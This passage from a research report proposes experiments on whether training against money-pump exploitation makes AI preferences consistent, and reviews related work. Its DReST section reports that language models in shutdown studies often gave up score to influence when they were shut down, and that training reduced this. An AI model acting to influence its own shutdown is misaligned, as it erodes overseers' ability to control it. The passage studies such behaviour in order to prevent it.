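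Position bias and reasoning are hard to separate from capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that reason before answering have an average bias equivalent to picking the favored position 63% of the time between equally attractive questions, compared with 79% for models that do not. Several of the most capable models were reasoning models, so their lower cycle rates may come partly from comparing the options more carefully in each session. In the tests with graded statements, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4 Nano's pass rate by 33 percentage points without further training.

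Surveying a finished model's choices also doesn't show which stage of training made them consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 Mini may have become more coherent than the full model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, so a stable preference can also come from training toward a specified target.

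Comparing one model before and after a stage of training is more informative. Ajayi and colleagues include one such pair, the pretrained base model of GLM-4.5 and the finished model. The finished model has also gone through post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The pass rate on graded statements was 10.1% for the base model and 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But the base model already responded to the differences between versions, since knowing which version was on offer helped to predict its choices on 99% of the statements.

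This suggests that pretraining taught GLM-4.5 the general direction of these preferences and that post-training made its choices follow the order more exactly. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the answers, which may show decreases too small to change a written answer. Post-training may also have made the model more decisive, so that it more often passed a test automatically by giving the same answer for all seven versions. This would be consistent with the drop in the share of tests with a reliable trend, from 87.4% to 79.1%. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and comparing the model before and after post-training cannot separate their effects.

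## Experiments that would settle the question

No published study has trained networks on money pumps within episodes and then tested their choices in separate episodes, so this report proposes the design below. Its test phase follows Brown and Young, whose maze agents chose between objects they had never seen together in training. Those agents lost no reward through conflicting choices, so the proposal adds episodes in which such choices reduce reward.

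### Training and test episodes

A small network chooses between 27 abstract symbols, which the experimenter divides into nine groups of three. In a *trading episode*, the network answers three questions about one group, such as A, B and C, in random order: "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A". If the answers form a cycle, a trader leads the network through one round of swaps, charging 1/3 for each, so the reward is −1. If the answers fit a ranking, the trader cannot profit and the reward is 0.

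All six rankings earn the same reward, so training favors consistency within the episode without favoring any symbol. A sum of separate rewards for each answer couldn't do this, so the reward depends on the three answers together. A network that answers by coin flip earns −0.25 on average. The network must pick a symbol each time, so it can't avoid the loss by refusing every trade. If swaps were optional, such refusal might be mistaken for consistency.

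The other half of training consists of *shape questions*, in which the network sees one symbol and has to answer whether it contains a curve. These questions have a right answer and involve no choice between symbols. Each input begins with a marker, "market" or "catalog", that indicates the type of episode.

After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and asks about pairs of symbols from different groups, with one question per fresh episode and the same reward for every answer. The 27 symbols make 351 pairs. A Steiner triple system arranges the symbols into 117 triples so that each pair appears in exactly one triple. Nine of these triples can serve as the training groups, which leaves 108 whose pairs never appeared in training. No reward depends on whether the choices within these 108 triples form a cycle, so if trading losses lower their cycle rate, they do so indirectly.

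### Four factors

Each exploited network has a control that starts from the same weights and sees the same questions. The trader charges the control in the same episodes as the exploited network, whatever the control answers. Both networks therefore lose the same amount at the same points in training, but only the exploited one can reduce its losses by changing its choices. Brown and Young's agents reached a cycle rate of roughly 9% without any reward for consistency. If we compared exploited networks only with the 25% cycle rate expected from coin flips, we might attribute to exploitation some consistency that ordinary training produces.

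The design also varies which weights the episodes share. In the shared condition, one network handles the trading episodes, answers the shape questions and takes the test. In the separate condition, a second network answers the shape questions and takes the test, so trading losses cannot affect the tested weights. Any difference between twins in that condition would mean the setup has an error. A third condition replaces the network with a table that has its own entry for each pair. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has global convergence guarantees only for tables, so the table is a useful check on the rest of the experiment.

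The third factor is memory. With a visible history, the input lists the episode's earlier questions and answers, so the network can answer two questions freely and then choose its last answer to avoid completing a circle. With a hidden history, the input shows only the marker and the current pair, without a step number, so the network has to change its underlying choices to avoid circles.

Finally, every network is tested twice, once with the "market" marker and once with the "catalog" marker. The "catalog" marker accompanied a different task in training, so the network could have learned to associate what it learned about trading with the "market" marker.

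Simple learners provide benchmarks for the results. The table assumes that training eliminates the two tabular learners' trading losses and spreads the scores in each group to 2, 0 and −2 on the value scale.

| Learner | Cycle rate on trained pairs, asked in fresh episodes | Cycle rate on pairs never offered |
|---|---|---|
| Table, history hidden | 0% | 25% |
| Table, history visible | 25% | 25% |
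| Value scale, history hidden | 3% | 8% |

The tabular learner with a visible history stays at 25% because it can avoid every loss at the last question. Either answer to the first question leaves it with the same prospects, so exact updates don't change that answer. A question asked at the start of a fresh episode is always a first question, so asking a network about the trained pairs again this way shows whether it learned a history rule or changed its choices, and asking about pairs it was never offered shows whether the change spread.

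### Measuring the change

The experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly from the network and calculate the cycle rate C without sampling noise. Asking each question with its options in both orders and averaging the results removes any preference for the first or second option.

C can fall because the network's choices have become more decisive, even if its exceptions to a common ranking remain. So the experimenter should also count cycles in the majority answers and add up the log-odds around each loop to see whether the exceptions have shrunk.

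During training, the experimenter also records −∇C·∇L, the rate at which the current updates change C on the 108 test triples. The experimenter calculates the gradient of C for this measurement but never uses it to train the network. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a fall of 5 percentage points in C corresponds to an average rate of −0.0005.

This record can show effects that are not visible in the final cycle rate. If trading episodes lower C and shape questions raise it by the same amount, a test at the end will show no change, but calculating the product separately for each type of episode will show both effects.

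The product is zero when all choices are at exactly even odds, because a small shift in one answer then makes one circle more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. The networks should therefore start with slightly random preferences, and the experimenter should track the product throughout training. Many training algorithms rescale the gradient before changing the weights, and for these the actual step should replace −∇L in the calculation.

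### How many networks the experiment needs

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as the experiment's power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a fall in the cycle rate from 25% to 20%, each arm of the experiment needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

or about 1,100 independent triples. If the control networks already had a cycle rate of 9%, as the maze agents roughly did, detecting the same proportional fall, to 7.2%, would take about 3,600.

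The 108 test triples from one network are not independent, because they depend on the same weights. If the results for two triples from the same network have a correlation of only 0.05, the 108 triples carry as much information as 17 independent ones. Detecting the fall from 25% to 20% then takes 65 networks in each arm, instead of the 11 that would be enough if the triples were independent. Adding triples hardly helps, since even an unlimited number from one network would carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

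The unit of replication should therefore be the *seed*, the number that determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its episodes. Each network contributes one cycle rate, and the analysis compares these rates between arms. If the rates have a standard deviation of s, each arm needs about 15.7 × s² / 0.05² networks, plus one to correct for small samples.

Nobody knows s for this experiment, but related work gives a rough idea. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained five copies of each of two language models to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs before shutdown, then tested whether they would give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The probability that they did so had a standard deviation of 0.041 across copies of Qwen3-8B and 0.068 across copies of Llama-3.1-8B. If cycle rates vary as much, each arm needs about 12 or 30 networks, respectively,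 to reliably detect a fall of 5 percentage points. With five networks per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only falls of at least about 8 or 14 points.

Using twins with the same starting weights reduces this requirement if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, about half as many pairs are enough. But showing that exploitation works only when history is hidden requires more networks, because the experimenter has to compare the effects under hidden and visible history directly. A significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the effects differ. Detecting a 5-point difference between them takes twice as many networks in each of the four groups.

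Varying exploitation, weight sharing and history gives 12 training conditions, so 30 networks in each would make 360. This is practical for small networks, since Brown and Young trained 298 agents. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting weights, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so. The experimenter should therefore repeat the main comparison with other settings and report the results for every seed.

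### What each result would mean

These readings assume that the exploited networks learned to avoid trading losses and that the experiment was large enough to detect a 5-point change.

| Result on pairs never offered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Exploited networks and their twins have the same cycle rate, no lower than before training | Training repairs the choices that cost reward, but the repair does not spread |
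| Exploited networks have a lower rate, but only with shared weights | Gradient coupling spreads the repair, so training penalizes these cycles indirectly |
| The rate is lower only with a hidden history | Networks that can see their history learn a history rule instead of changing their choices |
| The rate is lower with the "market" marker but not with "catalog" | Networks tie the repair to the context in which they learned it |
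| The rate falls equally in both twins | Other parts of training make choices consistent, and exploitation adds nothing |
| The rate is higher in exploited networks | Updates spread a bias or strengthen exceptions to the ranking |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, exploitation might lower the cycle rate only in networks that share weights and have no history, and even then only with the "market" marker. That result would show that the indirect penalty exists, but suggest that it has little effect on a deployed assistant that can read its conversation history and works in many formats.

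### A version for language models

A language model has preferences before reinforcement learning begins, so a low cycle rate afterwards is little evidence that the training made its choices consistent. The experimenter has to measure the rate before and after fine-tuning, in both exploited copies and controls, and compare the changes. If the rate falls from 18% to 10% in exploited copies and from 18% to 15% in controls, exploitation accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points.

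The options should be nearly tied, such as invented software plans that all meet a user's requirements, because models rarely choose in cycles when options differ greatly. The experimenter can find such pairs by keeping those on which the untrained model chooses each option at least 30% of the time. Some pairs will pass only because of how the question was worded, and will look less balanced under a different wording. To avoid mistaking this shift for an effect of training, the experimenter should select pairs with one set of wordings and measure the starting rate with another.

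In the visible-history condition, the trader's three questions are turns in one conversation. In the hidden-history condition, each question has its own session, and the experimenter calculates one reward from the three answers. The final test always uses fresh sessions, because a model that sees related questions together can make its answers agree, as Andrews and Sarkar found with forecasts. To test for context cues, the experimenter could train the model in ordinary chat and run half of the test in coding sessions.

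*Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that these experiments would need only modest compute. One pass through 2,048 prompts, with 32 answers to each, was enough to change how the two models chose on new types of task. The fine-tuning trained only small adapters added to the original weights, so switching off an adapter restores the original model exactly. This makes it easy to check that any change comes from the fine-tuning.

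The experimenter should also run the test on a base model, which has only been pretrained. If exploitation affects only finished assistants, earlier post-training may have taught them something that helps the lesson generalize.

### Penalties on several answers at once

If exploitation has no effect, the test may be unable to detect greater consistency, or the network may be unable to learn it. A *positive control* checks for these problems by training some networks in a way that should change the result. In the symbol experiment, the experimenter can add w × C to the loss, where w is a positive weight and C is the cycle rate on some of the pairs in the test. This adds −w|∇C|², which is never positive, to the rate at which C changes. The penalty therefore lowers C unless the rest of the training offsets it. If C falls and the test does not detect it, the test is faulty.

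Andrews proposes three penalties that could play this role for language models. Each is based on a theorem giving a condition that a model's answers meet if and only if some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could have produced them. Answers with a penalty of zero would therefore pass any other test of the same kind of consistency. One penalty, based on de Finetti's theorem, is the arbitrage profit someone could make by betting against the model at its stated probabilities.

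The second uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases at different prices. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend. When tea costs $2 and coffee costs $1, she buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. When the prices are swapped, she buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so each purchase suggests that she prefers the basket she bought, and the two purchases conflict. The conflict disappears if a rejected basket counts as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of what she spent. Her *critical cost efficiency index* is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.2. The same method also detects longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

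This index can miss a conflict when a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this problem with probability 1 if the model always spends its whole budget.

The third penalty uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to test beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40, it spends a small budget on 11 rain tickets and 10 dry ones. When the prices are reversed, it spends a larger budget on 30 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. If an extra dollar is never worth more to the model than the one before, it should buy more of the 60-cent ticket only if it assigns that outcome a probability of at least 60%. The model bought more of the 60-cent ticket both times, so it would have to assign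 at least 60% to both rain and dry weather, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

Afriat's test finds no conflict in these purchases because the larger basket cost more than the small budget. Andrews measures the conflict by ignoring differences between holdings below a threshold and raising that threshold until the conflict disappears. Here it disappears when 11 tickets no longer count as more than 10, so the penalty is 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09.

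During training, the model would answer each question in a separate session, and the experimenter would calculate one penalty for the whole batch. Andrews suggests including several wordings of the same problem so the penalty also covers conflicts between wordings. A second model could search for problems that expose more conflicts.

Andrews reports no training results. Some tests may leave little room for training to improve consistency. He cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 already had an average efficiency index above 0.997 when it chose between two goods. A positive control therefore needs harder problems, with more goods and more budgets, on which the model starts out inconsistent.

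### Rewards that link separate rounds

Thornley and colleagues have already trained agents with a reward that depends on choices across sessions. They used this reward, called *DReST* (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), to teach agents to vary their run length. In a series of 32 rounds with two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always chose the same length would get only about 20% of the normal reward in the last round.

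Thornley and colleagues trained tabular agents in one grid world at a time, so their results could not show whether the behavior generalizes to others. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 with new layouts. They used two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar choices. The table gives averages over five seeds. Randomness runs from 0 to 1, and usefulness is the share of coin value the agent collects out of what is available for the run length it chose.

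| Agent | Randomness, ordinary reward | Randomness, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The learned randomness therefore carried over to new environments. Agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on the training worlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness also made the PPO and A2C agents more useful on the test by reducing overfitting. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that usefulness is measured relative to run length. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an ideal DReST agent collects 3 on average and an agent that always takes the long run collects 4, but both have a usefulness of 1.

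In the later experiments, the probability of choosing the longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama-3.1-8B, both on types of task left out of training.

These experiments also included a harder test, in which a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for every run length. Training had not included such gambles. The average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. Greater randomness alone doesn't explain this, since it would have moved Llama's probability toward 0.5. But Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it for every run length, so it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown more broadly than intended.

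These results show that a reward linking separate rounds can change choices in new sessions, and that the change can spread to a different kind of choice. They don't show that such a reward can remove cycles, and DReST should create them. Suppose an ideal DReST agent always prefers a good long run to a bad one, but chooses at random between a short run and either of them. It will choose the good long run over the bad one, the bad one over the short run, and the short run over the good one 25% of the time, which is the same cycle rate as choosing between every pair by coin flip. An experimenter can therefore use DReST to confirm that the test detects a rise in the cycle rate, but needs a penalty on cycles to confirm that it detects a fall.

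### Results that would leave the question open

The experiment could not show whether a repair spreads if the exploited networks never learned to avoid trading losses. It would also be inconclusive if the estimate had a wide margin of error. For example, a fall of 2 percentage points, plus or minus 5, is compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the experiment was designed to detect.

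A fall in C would also be ambiguous if the number of majority cycles and the log-odds around the loops stayed the same, because the underlying conflict would remain.

Even a clear effect might depend on the share of trading episodes in training. The proposed design uses 50%, while ordinary training may include very few. The experimenter could repeat the main comparison at 5% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, trading episodes initially contribute a hundredth as much to each update as at 50%, so a short experiment could miss an effect that would build up over a longer one.

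If the cycle rate fell in the language models but not in the small networks, the cause might be something the language models learned from text, such as the idea that circular preferences are irrational. Losing a few trades could then teach them to apply that idea. This would matter for language models, but it would not show that reinforcement learning spreads consistency in networks without that background. If the rate fell only in the small networks, the language models might need more training, or they might be better at keeping the lesson within one context. Testing several sizes of model with different amounts of trading could help distinguish these explanations.
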